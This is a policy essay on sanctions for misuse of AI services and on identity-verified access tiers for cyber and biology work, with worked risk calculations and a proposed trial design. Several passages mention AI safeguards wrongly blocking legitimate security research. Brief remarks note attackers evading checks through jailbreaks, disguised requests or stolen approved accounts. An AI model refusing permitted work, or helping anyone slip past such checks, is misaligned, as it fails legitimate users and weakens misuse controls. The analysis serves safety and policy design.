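After a comment was deleted, its author broke the rules less, and in threads with 20 or fewer comments, other people did too. *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy* (Srinivasan, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues, 2019) also found that deletion caused an immediate drop in rule-breaking in a Reddit debating community, but no evidence of wider improvements. An AI company can't expect deletions in a private chat to change how other people behave, because nobody else sees the chat.

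Two randomised trials on the neighbourhood network Nextdoor tested hiding offensive content from readers. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) reports that in the second trial, software removed almost all offensive posts from the newsfeeds of 50,000 people and left another 50,000 people's feeds unchanged. Views of those posts fell by 95%, but the people with cleaner feeds didn't visit more often or write fewer offensive posts. The trials didn't test how hiding a post affects its author, but they suggest that a company should value a silent filter for the harm it blocks and not count on it to improve anyone's behaviour.

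### Explaining the decision

*Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert, 2019) used regression models on a sample of 32 million Reddit posts and found that users who were told why a post had been removed had lower odds of another removal. Explanations from human moderators did no better than those from bots, which is encouraging for a company with millions of users. The University of Florida describes a smaller study of about 10,000 Reddit users in which removals were associated with fewer later violations, especially when moderators gave a reason.

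These are correlations. Moderators choose whom to write to, and they may take more trouble over people who seem likely to listen.

Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026) analysed 11.8 million moderation events on Reddit between 2021 and 2025 in *Who, Why, and How*. Users moderated by a bot were the most likely to keep posting without further trouble. Those who heard from an anonymous "modteam" account were the most likely to post much less afterwards. The same caution applies to these findings, because bots may handle the easier cases, such as a missing tag.

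Zhou and colleagues also found that some message styles associated with less resistance in routine cases, including long explanations and direct personal address, could backfire in serious ones. Only 33 of the 480 combinations they tested held up after they corrected for running so many tests, so the details need confirming. Still, a company shouldn't assume that a message written for someone who shared a password will also work on someone it suspects of fraud.

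The evidence is firmer for explaining a rule before anyone breaks it. In *Post Guidance for Online Communities*, Horta Ribeiro, West and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 97,616 Reddit users to see, or not see, automatic guidance while drafting a post. If a title needed a question mark, for example, the page displayed a message saying so and wouldn't accept the post without one. People who got the guidance submitted 13% fewer posts, but 5.8% more of their posts were still up after three days, and Reddit's automatic filter removed 35% fewer. These users only needed to know the rule, and they learned it without any extra work by moderators.

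### A warning sent on suspicion

AI companies often have to decide what to do about users who look risky but haven't been caught breaking a rule. *Reducing Sexual Predation and Victimization Through Warnings and Awareness among High-Risk Users* (Takano, Nishiguchi and Toriumi, 2025) describes a randomised trial of warnings to such users on Pigg Party, a Japanese chat app popular with teenage girls. The trial used a model of players' social contacts to predict who would soon commit or suffer a violation linked to sexual grooming. Each day the app warned up to 200 of the highest-risk players that their way of playing resembled that of people who had run into trouble, and reminded them not to share contact details, arrange meetings or send pictures of themselves.

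The trial compared 12,842 high-risk players in the group that got messages with 12,844 in a group that didn't. The researchers inferred gender from players' avatars.

| Days after the message | Women's violations | Men's violations |
|---|---|---|
| 1–14 | −22% | −11% |
| 15–28 | −16% | +8% |
| 29–56 | −11% | +1% |
| 57–84 | −14% | −2% |
| 85–112 | −5% | +10% |

The first four results for women are statistically significant, and none of the results for men are. Takano and colleagues suggest the message worked on potential victims but not on likely offenders. A girl who sends a predator the photos he asks for has also broken the app's rules, so a drop in violations can mean fewer girls were manipulated. But the data don't show who was a predator and who was a victim, and the men's results are too imprecise to rule out a small effect.

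Women who received the message a second time broke the rules about a third less often for four weeks. A third message had no detectable effect. Players may have stopped paying attention, or those still receiving messages by then may have been people whom no message would influence.

The trial detected no drop in how often players used the app, so the warnings did them little harm. In the running example, a wrongful ban does 100 units of harm and a missed misuser does 1,000. If a warning does 1 unit of harm to an honest user and prevents 22% of the harm a misuser would do, it leads to less expected harm than either a ban or doing nothing when the chance of misuse is between about 0.5% and 11%. If attackers ignore warnings, as the men on Pigg Party may have done, a warning prevents no harm and is never the best choice.

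### Longer blocks and quarantines

*Trajectories of Blocked Community Members* (Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2019) found no sign that longer suspensions prevent reoffending better than shorter ones. They should if milder penalties work by deterrence. The paper studied 6,026 Wikipedia editors whom moderators had temporarily blocked for the first time, for offences such as personal attacks and repeatedly undoing each other's edits. Moderators blocked 38.5% of them again within six months. (The paper's introduction gives 18% for "established members" without explaining the difference.) Editors blocked for more than a day reoffended about as often as those blocked for a day or less, but more of them left Wikipedia within a month (30%, compared with 24%).

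Moderators may give longer blocks to worse offenders, which could hide a real deterrent effect. The study can't rule that out.

Blocked editors who apologised were less likely to reoffend, and so were those whose block a moderator shortened, typically by less than a day. Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil think these editors reoffended less because they felt fairly treated. But moderators may instead be good at spotting who has learned a lesson, in which case granting more appeals wouldn't reform anybody.

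Restrictions can limit harm even when they don't reform anyone. In 2018 and 2019 Reddit "quarantined" two large communities, r/TheRedPill and r/The_Donald, over misogynistic and racist content. It put a warning screen in front of them and removed them from search results and recommendations, but let members keep using them. To isolate the effect of the quarantine, *Quarantined! Examining the Effects of a Community-Wide Moderation Intervention on Reddit* (Chandrasekharan, Jhaver and colleagues, 2020) compared each with 100 similar communities over the six months before and after. The flow of new members fell by 79.5% at r/TheRedPill and 58% at r/The_Donald, but existing members used about as much hateful language as before.

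A full ban can also push users elsewhere. When Reddit banned the racist community r/CoonTown in 2015, many of its users moved to r/The_Donald and more than doubled their posting there, according to earlier research that Chandrasekharan and colleagues cite.

A rate limit on an AI account could work like a quarantine, slowing a phishing gang without changing its intentions.

### Strikes, training and second chances

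Meta used to give Facebook users long penalties quickly, including 30-day blocks on posting. In *How We’re Improving Facebook’s Penalty System*, Bickert (2023), then Meta's vice president of content policy, announced that restrictions would typically begin at the seventh violation, after several warnings and explanations. Serious violations, such as terrorism and child exploitation, would still bring immediate consequences. Bickert said the long blocks had frustrated well-meaning users and had sometimes let bad actors stay on the site longer, because Meta can't see a pattern of violations from someone who can't post.

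Bickert supported the change with an internal finding that nearly 80% of users with few strikes don't break the rules again within 60 days. YouTube's *An update to Community Guidelines warnings* reports that more than 80% of creators who get a warning never break its rules again.

Neither figure shows that warnings work, because neither has a comparison group. In the 2022 Facebook study, users whose comments fell just short of deletion averaged 0.23 violations in the following week, so at least 77% of them had none, even though Facebook generally hadn't warned them. A week is much shorter than 60 days, and more people reoffend over a longer period. But most people who break a rule once probably wouldn't have broken it again soon anyway, and a company that warns them all can easily mistake this for an effect of the warning.

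Since 2023, YouTube has also let creators who receive a warning take a short course on the policy they broke. YouTube says the warning then expires after 90 days, unless they break the same policy in that time. Social Media Today reports that Meta later copied the idea for creators' first violations. Training gives people a reason to read the rules, but an attacker can complete it as easily as anyone else.

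YouTube has also started to soften permanent bans by letting some creators apply for a new channel a year after it terminated their old one. The new channel starts with no subscribers, and creators terminated for copyright infringement can't apply. YouTube describes the programme as a gradual pilot and gives no figures on how many returning creators break the rules again. Those figures would be useful because there are few other chances to see what banned people do when a company knowingly lets them back.

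### Extra checks on card payments

Payment companies use a different middle step, an extra identity check. European Union rules that took effect in 2019 generally require someone paying online to prove who they are in two ways, such as with a password and a phone. The provider can skip this check if its software rates the payment as low-risk and its overall fraud rate on such payments is low enough. For cards, the EU's Delegated Regulation 2018/389 sets lower fraud-rate limits for larger payments. The last column applies each limit to the largest payment it covers.

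| Payment up to | Highest fraud rate allowed | Fraud per payment at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | €0.13 |
| €250 | 0.06% | €0.15 |
| €500 | 0.01% | €0.05 |

Providers can't use this exemption for payments above €500. A provider whose fraud rate exceeds the limit for payments of a given size two quarters in a row has to go back to checking those payments. Providers that are good at spotting fraud can therefore bother their customers less.

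The checks seem to reduce fraud. The European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank reported in 2024 that fraud rates on card payments were about ten times higher when the other party was outside the European Economic Area, where the checks may not be required. Cross-border payments are riskier anyway, so the difference can't be attributed to the checks alone.

Fraud rates also leave out the honest customers who abandon a purchase because of the check. Suppose a shop makes €20 on a €100 sale. At the highest fraud rate the rules allow, skipping the check costs 13 cents per payment. If the check drives away one honest customer in 150, the lost profit is just as large. The exemption exists because checking every small payment could easily do more harm than the fraud it prevents.

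A regulator couldn't simply copy these limits for AI. Cardholders notice payments they didn't make and complain to the bank, so a provider's fraud rate is fairly well known. But the victim of a phishing email doesn't know which model wrote it. An AI company that missed more misuse would have a lower recorded misuse rate, and a rule like this would allow it to check even less.

### Limits and rerouting at AI companies

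When OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in early 2026, it rerouted users whose activity looked like a cybersecurity risk to a less capable model. In *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user complained of "false triggers about cybersecurity" and pasted what appears to be the company's guidance. According to that guidance, rerouted users could regain access by verifying themselves, and OpenAI planned to add notices telling people about the rerouting.

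That is one person's account, but if a service reroutes users without telling them, careless users have no reason to change their behavior, nor honest users to verify.

OpenAI's limits for businesses that use its cybersecurity models are easier to notice, because blocked requests return an error that names the cyber policy. OpenAI says it is still calibrating the system, which may sometimes flag legitimate security research. For customers whose data it has agreed not to keep, OpenAI also blocks individual suspicious requests, sometimes partway through an answer, because it has less history to review later.

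Judging whether these seven-day limits deter misuse requires knowing how many customers set off the checks again after the limits end. The same is true of Google's practice of warning developers before it limits or suspends them. Anthropic's half-yearly counts of bans, appeals and overturned bans don't show this, because they don't track users over time. OpenAI hasn't said whether its first safety report will include a repeat-offence rate.

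### Who gets flagged again

Most of these studies concern people who might improve. Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil left out accounts that existed only to cause disruption, on the grounds that such users have no reason to reform. *Prosocial Design in Trust and Safety* (2025), a review of ways to encourage better behaviour online, says researchers in this field assume that some rule-breakers are acting in good faith or can change. That assumption fits a student who shares an account or a marketer who doesn't know the rules on political content, but not someone extorting hospitals.

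A strike system can handle both careless users and attackers if the careless users stop after a warning and the attackers don't. Suppose a company warns 100 flagged users, of whom 92 are careless and 8 are attackers. If 20% of the careless users and 80% of the attackers are flagged again, that leaves about 25 people, of whom about 26% are attackers, up from 8% in the original group. Being flagged twice is therefore much stronger evidence that a user is an attacker than being flagged once.

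But the 92 might instead be security testers doing legitimate work. They have nothing to correct after a warning, so 95% of them are flagged again the next week. The attackers have learned from the warning to disguise their requests, so only 30% of them are flagged again. About 90 people are therefore flagged a second time, and only 2 or 3 of them are attackers. With each further strike, the company becomes more confident that the people it flags are attackers, even though its evidence is getting worse. Under a rule like Facebook's, a tester who set off the classifier every working day would reach the seventh strike in the second week.

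When a user is flagged again, a company should consider whether the first flag was a mistake. A second abusive comment usually means the person ignored the warning, but a second flag for dual-use work may only mean that the person still has the same job. Before imposing a harsher sanction, the company needs new information, such as whether a client gave permission for the work or whether there is evidence of a victim.

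Replacing bans with temporary suspensions may weaken protection against attackers less than it seems. Suppose an attacker does steady harm for 30 days before each sanction. A ban stops them only until they open a new account, and a seven-day suspension stops them for that long or for seven days, whichever is shorter.

| Days needed to get a new account | Harm prevented by repeated 7-day suspensions | Harm prevented by repeated bans |
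|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 3% |
| 5 | 14% | 14% |
| 10 | 19% | 25% |
| 60 | 19% | 67% |
| Never succeeds | 19% | 100% |

A ban and a temporary suspension are equally weak against anyone who can return with a new account within a week. A ban works much better against people who find it hard to return. If the company checks identity documents or payment cards, that group includes anyone without a second one.

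If a suspended attacker waits to get the old account back, the company also already knows their history. If that lets the company catch them after 10 days instead of 30, repeated suspensions prevent 41% of the harm, which is more than a ban prevents when the attacker needs 10 days to get a new account. A careful attacker would see this and open a new account anyway, so suspensions have this advantage mostly against lazy attackers.

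### A trial for AI accounts

None of these studies randomly assigned people to a ban or a milder sanction. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues explained in 2022 that companies hesitate to run such experiments because leaving harmful content up can hurt people and attackers could exploit the randomisation. An AI company can avoid most of the first problem by continuing to block harmful requests from everyone in the trial and varying only what happens to their accounts.

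The trial should include only people the company was about to ban, so that nobody gets a harsher sanction than they would have anyway. It should leave out suspected biological attacks, child abuse and threats of violence, where one mistake could be disastrous. The company would then assign everyone else at random to one of five responses:

- a block on the harmful request and nothing more
- a warning that names the rule
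- a one-day suspension with the same notice
- a seven-day suspension with the same notice
- a permanent ban with the same notice and an appeal.

The first group provides the comparison that Meta's and YouTube's figures lack. Accounts that share a payment card or device should go into the same group. Otherwise, an attacker could open several accounts and keep using the one that received the lightest penalty.

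The company would count each person's misuse for 90 days, including on any new accounts it could link to them. The count should start on the day of the sanction, so that the results reflect the harm a suspension prevents while it lasts. Reviewers who don't know which group a person was in should check a random sample of conversations as well as the flagged ones. Otherwise people who had only learned to avoid the classifier would count as successes. The company should also record what honest users lost and how many of them left.

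Before assigning users to a ban or a warning, staff should note whether each one looks honest, careless or deliberately harmful, because an average across all users could hide the most important result. Suppose each group in the trial has 9,500 careless users and 500 attackers. After a ban, 10% of the careless users and 60% of the attackers misuse the service again, a total of 1,250 people. After a warning, 5% of the careless users and 70% of the attackers do, a total of 825. The warning group has about a third fewer repeat offenders, but if each attacker does 100 times as much harm as a careless user, total harm is about 15% higher.

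The trial would need about 350 attackers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 70% among them. If one in 20 participants were attackers, each group would need about 7,000 people, for a total of 35,000. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, or about 63,000 a day, though many of those may have been fake accounts that would provide little useful data for such a trial.

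## Whether identity-checked access tiers sort users well

Penetration testers can best justify their work by citing the client's permission, but models may refuse more often when a user mentions it. A trust tier lets staff check such claims. Users apply for a level of access, the company checks their identity, organisation or purpose, and those it approves face fewer blocks.

An identity check could separate an attacker from a tester who types the same words. Anthropic and OpenAI both run programmes that use such checks, mostly for cybersecurity.

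### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic relaunched its programme for security professionals on 6 October 2026. According to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the safeguards on the company's general models "block most cyber work", and approved users get looser safeguards. The programme used to have one level of access and now has three, which are described in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

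| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work allowed | Responding to break-ins, analysing malware, confirming that reported flaws are real | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits and attack tools | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids, research into the most severe techniques |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
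| Users | No default limit for organisations | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

To prove their identity, individuals need a physical government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations must also give their legal name, address and registration number. Applicants for Defense Access then only have to describe the work, accept the terms and meet some security requirements.

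Applicants for Red Team Access must provide evidence of their testing work. An established testing firm can show a professional accreditation or a recent credit for finding a published software flaw. A smaller firm with neither must have a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with offensive security certificates, and a recent redacted report, contract or client reference. A company's in-house team must document its security programme and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Applicants for Specialized Access must show that they are authorised to test critical systems and explain what they can't do with Red Team Access. Anthropic reviews those applications with the US government.

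The security duties also increase with each tier. Defense Access requires a second proof of identity at login and new API keys at least every seven days. From 15 December, the login method must also resist phishing, and long-lived keys are banned. Red Team Access adds company-controlled devices, limits on outbound network traffic, and background checks. Specialized Access adds single sign-on and malware protection. Organisations mostly attest to these controls themselves.

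Rejected applicants can try again after seven days. Applicants who qualify only for a lower tier than they requested get that tier while Anthropic reviews the rest of the request. Anthropic can withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. No tier allows mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (which overload a system until it stops working), physical damage, extortion, election interference or any request with stated malicious intent.

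### OpenAI's two tiers

OpenAI's Daybreak programme has a Blue tier for defensive work such as incident response and malware analysis, and a Red tier for advanced, authorised security assessments and controlled vulnerability research. OpenAI says the access each tier gives depends on the model.

| Model | Not approved | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
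| GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard, unless the organisation also has Red approval | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after separate approval |

Individuals can apply only for Blue, so approval makes no difference to them on the GPT-6.2 models.

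Approval alone doesn't change anything for organisations either. An owner or administrator has to enable Daybreak for particular users or projects. In the Codex app, the user must then switch on a toggle that is off by default. Anthropic likewise makes most organisations assign access to roles or workspaces. These steps stop a company's approval from loosening the safeguards on everything it does, including products its customers use. They also cause refusals that look like false positives when an approved tester has just forgotten to switch on the toggle.

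### One penetration test at each level

Suppose a tester wants a model to write an exploit for a flaw in a shop's website, to find out whether a thief could reach the customer database. The shop has agreed to the test in writing.

Users without an access tier don't get Claude Fable 5.1's help with penetration testing or exploit writing. Anthropic redirects those requests to its Opus models, the newest of which also has conservative safeguards.

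With Defense Access, Claude can help the tester confirm that the flaw is real and judge how serious it is, but the penetration test requires Red Team Access. This division is awkward because the surest way to confirm a flaw is often to exploit it.

With Red Team Access, Claude can write the exploit, though Anthropic warns that its safeguards will still block some approved work. If the shop has its own testing team, it needs no further approval. An outside firm needs separate approval to work for clients. This is usually for a managed service, in which the firm's staff use Claude and the client receives only finished work that the staff have reviewed. Claude won't carry out a denial-of-service attack at any tier, even to test whether the shop's own site would survive one.

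An unapproved tester faces the standard safeguards on OpenAI's models. Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol but not on GPT-6.2 Astra, and OpenAI reserves advanced assessments for Red. Once Red is approved and switched on, the tester can use GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6.2 Astra or GPT-5.6 Cyber. OpenAI lets approved users test systems they don't own if they have explicit permission, but they can't pass their access on to a client.

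Both companies check the team much more closely than they check each test. Someone at an approved firm would send the same request whether or not the target shop had agreed to be tested. A tier makes an unauthorised attack less likely because it limits who can ask, but it doesn't show the model whether this particular shop agreed.

### Access for biologists

Biologists have had fewer options because Fable's block on professional biology left them with Opus models, according to Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*. The Life Sciences Verification Program is meant to fix this by giving approved scientists Claude Mythos 5.1 with safeguards designed for professional research, while leaving the other safeguards in place. By September, Anthropic had enrolled the first participants in partnership with the US government and planned to admit more.

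OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for "select institutions" that have service agreements with the company. OpenAI looks at their biosafety and security controls, among other things. It acknowledges that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work.

Institutional vetting has a serious weakness in biology, because the person with the best credentials may also be the most capable of an attack. Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at a US Army laboratory, would have passed a check on employer and qualifications. The FBI concluded that he sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001, though he died before any trial.

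### What a good check can do

A company can use a passport to identify who would answer for a crime, but not to find out whether that person plans to commit one. A certificate shows skill, which a criminal can have too. These checks still help, because someone who has given their real name has more to lose and can't escape a bad record as easily as a person with only an email address. Faking the evidence also takes effort, so many attackers won't try.

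Suppose 10,000 people want help writing exploits, and 1,000 of them are attackers. Suppose also that 60% of the 9,000 honest people apply and pass, while 5% of the attackers apply and a fifth of those pass. The approved group then has 5,400 honest users and 10 attackers, so attackers make up about 0.2% of it, compared with 10% of the people who wanted help.

If access is worth 100 to each honest user and each attacker would do 10,000 of harm with it, opening the capability to everyone brings gains of 900,000 and harm of 10 million. Opening it only to approved users brings gains of 540,000 and harm of 100,000. But if each attacker could do 1,000,000 of harm, the 10 who got through would do 10 million, far more than the honest users would gain. A check that is good enough for penetration testing can therefore be much too weak for work on dangerous viruses.

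These pass rates are invented, and the result depends heavily on them. If the company approved 10% of the attackers instead of 1%, those attackers would do 1 million of harm even in the penetration-testing case, and the company should keep the capability closed.

The check also raises the share of attackers among people outside the tier. In the example, 3,600 honest people and 990 attackers remain there, so the share rises from 10% to about 22%. An honest tester who can't get approved now looks more suspicious to the company than before the programme existed, though their behaviour hasn't changed. If the company responds by banning people more readily for unapproved requests, the tier leaves that tester worse off.

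### The objection that attackers never apply

In the example, identity checks keep out attackers who won't show a passport, because only people who apply can get access. Critics' objection that real attackers won't identify themselves is much stronger if attackers have another route, such as a jailbreak, a stolen account or a model they can download. In that case the tier still spares approved defenders some false positives, but the strict default gives little protection and still wrongly blocks other legitimate users.

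So how well the tier works depends on the safeguards outside it. If anyone can get an exploit from the general model by rephrasing the request twice, checking passports for access to the tier achieves very little.

Supporters of differential access think the companies can gain something even if attackers eventually catch up. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, argues that developers should control access to powerful cyber capabilities so that defenders benefit more than attackers. Under its proposal, low-risk capabilities could be widely available, riskier ones would go to suitable users, and the most dangerous would be closed by default, though developers should still look for ways to get them to legitimate defenders.

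Anthropic used similar reasoning for Project Glasswing, which gave organisations that secure critical software early access to its Mythos models. *Expanding Project Glasswing* argues that a general release would need safeguards that are both strong and precise, and that no developer had built them yet, as far as the company knew. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic expands AI security program to shield critical infrastructure* reported the company's warning that similar systems could be widely available within six to 12 months, including to malicious actors.

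A head start of that length is useful only if defenders find flaws and software owners install the fixes before it ends. If defenders find 1,000 flaws in six months, but owners install fixes for only 400 before attackers get a comparable model, the other 600 are still open. The programme may also mostly help the organisations that need it least, because a bank with its own red team can apply on the first day, while a small clinic probably doesn't know the programme exists.

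Defenders can also benefit from a model without direct access to it. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the riskiest behaviour occurs when a user can steer a model directly, and that the risk is much lower when the user receives only a specific output, such as a patch. Anthropic's Claude Security product takes this approach by letting enterprise customers have Mythos scan their code for flaws and suggest fixes, each of which a person has to approve.

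This avoids much of the difficulty of judging people, and it could reach the clinic through a supplier. It does less for penetration testers, who need the exploit itself. A detailed list of flaws can also do harm if the scanned code is open source and other companies run it too.

### The Daybreak losses of August 2026

In August 2026, some individuals lost access to Daybreak Blue because of an error by OpenAI. The company wrote that it had "corrected a technical issue" in its verification process and removed access from the affected accounts. It asked some users to verify again but did not promise to restore their access.

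That explanation is consistent with two mistakes. The faulty process may have approved people who didn't qualify, whom the correction then removed, or the correction may have removed people who did qualify. OpenAI didn't say in its statement how many users each mistake affected.

Two users described access problems in *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), a thread on OpenAI's forum, but nobody has confirmed their reports. One lost access without notice after more than a month. Support blamed a technical issue and told the user to reapply. The new check found the user ineligible, and support said it could neither restore the old result nor change the new one. The other user exchanged more than 20 messages with AI support without learning why their status had changed.

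A second thread, *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*, describes a user who had been approved since April but whose work email address couldn't be used with the stronger account security that OpenAI was about to require. Support suggested a personal address. The user opened a new account, completed the identity check run by Persona, a verification company, and failed.

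Another user in that thread saved a log of their browser's traffic, which showed the account as eligible before the check and the verification as "failed" afterwards. The user said this didn't prove they should have passed. They only wanted to know whether OpenAI had recorded Persona's result correctly, but support kept replying that it couldn't override results.

A handful of complaints can't show how often the check fails honest people, but they illustrate why users need a way to correct mistakes. According to OpenAI's guidance at the time, verification did not allow retries or appeals, and support could not explain or override a result. Someone rejected because of a blurred photo could not use a valid passport to correct the error.

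Anthropic lets people reapply after seven days, which helps honest applicants a lot but also gives attackers more attempts. Suppose an honest tester has a 70% chance of passing each time and a fake company has a 10% chance.

| Attempts allowed | Honest testers approved | Fake companies approved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 10% |
| 3 | 97% | 27% |
| 10 | Nearly 100% | 65% |

I'd allow two or three attempts and then have a person review the whole file, because honest applicants get most of the benefit from the early attempts, while most of the extra risk comes from later ones. The table assumes that each attempt's outcome is random and independent of the others. That assumption is wrong for a tester who fails because they don't have the required certificate, since trying again next week won't help.

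### People the tiers leave out

The eligibility rules can also shut out honest people. Anthropic doesn't offer its programme on the free plan, and both companies normally limit individuals to the lower tier. A freelance penetration tester with 20 years of experience can't apply for Red Team Access as an individual, while a firm that is barely a year old can apply if it employs two certified testers and has the right paperwork.

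The October change may have made this worse for some users. Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), an email sent to one organisation in September, says that "basic pentesting", red teaming and bug bounty work will no longer be blocked by default. Under the new tiers, penetration testing needs Red Team Access. Independent bug bounty hunters can still get Defense Access, which covers confirming a flaw but not the full range of offensive work.

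Security testers without access are at a disadvantage. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions on Violative Cyber Content* (2026), someone who ran into Claude Code's new safeguards that April wrote that AI agents let red teams reach their objectives much faster. If that is right, freelancers without access will lose work to approved firms, even when the freelancers are better testers.

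Teams outside the United States have also had a harder time getting access. Until October, Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to some vetted US organisations, according to *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026), a Korean summary of the change. Foreign teams can now apply, but Specialized Access still involves a review with the US government. A foreign team that tests a power grid outside the US would have to describe that work to the US government, and its own government might forbid that.

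User limits can cause errors as well. In Claude Console, Anthropic's service for developers, every administrator counts towards the 75 users allowed with Red Team Access. If an organisation goes over its limit by even one user, all its workspaces lose access until it removes someone.

### What applicants have to reveal

Approved users give up some privacy. They hand over identity documents, and Anthropic requires data retention unless their organisation has an exemption. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* sets the period at 30 days for prompts and outputs on Mythos-class models. Anthropic says it then deletes them automatically, unless the law requires it to keep them or its safety systems have flagged them.

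The exception means a user can lose privacy over a false flag even when no sanction follows. Penetration testers have the most to lose, because their logs may describe unfixed holes in a client's systems, which would give a thief a list of targets. Some clients will reasonably refuse to let a tester use a service on those terms, which excludes the tester just as a failed check would.

Anthropic is introducing a system that lets eligible enterprises store this data on infrastructure they control. By default, the customer does any human review. This protects the customer's secrets but works poorly if the customer is the one misusing the model. Anthropic says it can still detect and respond to misuse, but it would rely more on its automated systems and less on its own staff to do so.

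### Stolen accounts and insiders

The more useful an approved account is, the more an attacker will pay for it. A stolen Red Team account lets a criminal use a model that will write exploits, under the name of a reputable firm. According to a VKTR headline, an unauthorised group reportedly gained access to "Anthropic's Most Dangerous AI" within days of its launch. If so, restricting the model to selected organisations didn't keep others out.

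The required security controls are aimed at this problem, and they seem worthwhile. If a key expires after seven days and a thief steals it at a random moment, it works for the thief for three and a half days on average. A key that doesn't expire works until somebody notices the theft. In a 2025 report on its safeguards, which described a smaller scheme with manual checks, Anthropic also wrote that it pays outside companies to watch forums and black markets for leaked credentials, and that it vets the information security of users it exempts from its classifiers.

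Limiting the number of users helps because small risks add up. Suppose 100 organisations each have 75 people with Red Team Access, and each person has a 1-in-10,000 chance per year of turning criminal or losing control of their account. Across all 7,500 people, the chance of at least one such case in a year is 53%. With 25 people in each organisation, that chance falls to 22%.

An insider who starts misusing the model is harder to catch than someone who steals an approved user's account. The thief may log in from an unfamiliar place, but the insider uses the usual computer at the usual time. The insider's requests don't stand out either, because colleagues routinely ask for exploits too. When the company loosens the classifier for approved users, it becomes less able to notice misuse by the people who could do the most damage with the model.

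Checking the target would help more than another check on the person. A testing firm could register the addresses each client has authorised it to attack, and the AI company could block tests against anything else. This would confirm the client's permission for every job, including jobs by freelancers. It would be less useful when a tester only asks for code and runs it elsewhere, and clients would have to trust the AI company with a list of the systems being tested.

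### Figures that would show whether tiers work

Neither Anthropic's guide to its programme nor OpenAI's guide to Daybreak gives an approval rate, a rejection rate or a rate of abuse by approved users. Without these rates, outsiders can't tell whether real tiers resemble the example above, in which an honest person was 60 times as likely as an attacker to be approved.

A company's approval rate is weak evidence of how well its identity check sorts users. A 90% rate could mean that the check is too easy or that attackers aren't applying. A low rate could mean that the company is catching fakes or that it is rejecting freelancers who have the wrong documents.

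Companies could measure how often attackers pass an identity check by hiring testers to submit fake applications. If testers submitted 200 applications from invented firms and 10 succeeded, the check would miss about 5% of fakes of that quality. A hostile government could make more convincing fakes, for example by registering a real company and waiting a year before applying.

To estimate how often it wrongly rejects applicants, Anthropic could audit a random sample of rejections, as it would a sample of bans, and include people who never reapplied. It could also report how many rejected applicants succeed on a later attempt. If most of them get in after replacing a broken link or a screenshot, the check was mainly a test of their paperwork.

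The abuse rate among approved users matters most, but the company has to investigate users inside and outside the tier equally closely. It could pick 3,000 approved users and 3,000 unapproved users who ask for similar work, and have investigators examine both groups in the same way, including whether the targets had given permission. The identity checks would be sorting users very well if investigators found misuse by 300 unapproved users and 6 approved ones, but collecting passports would achieve very little if the numbers were 300 and 250.
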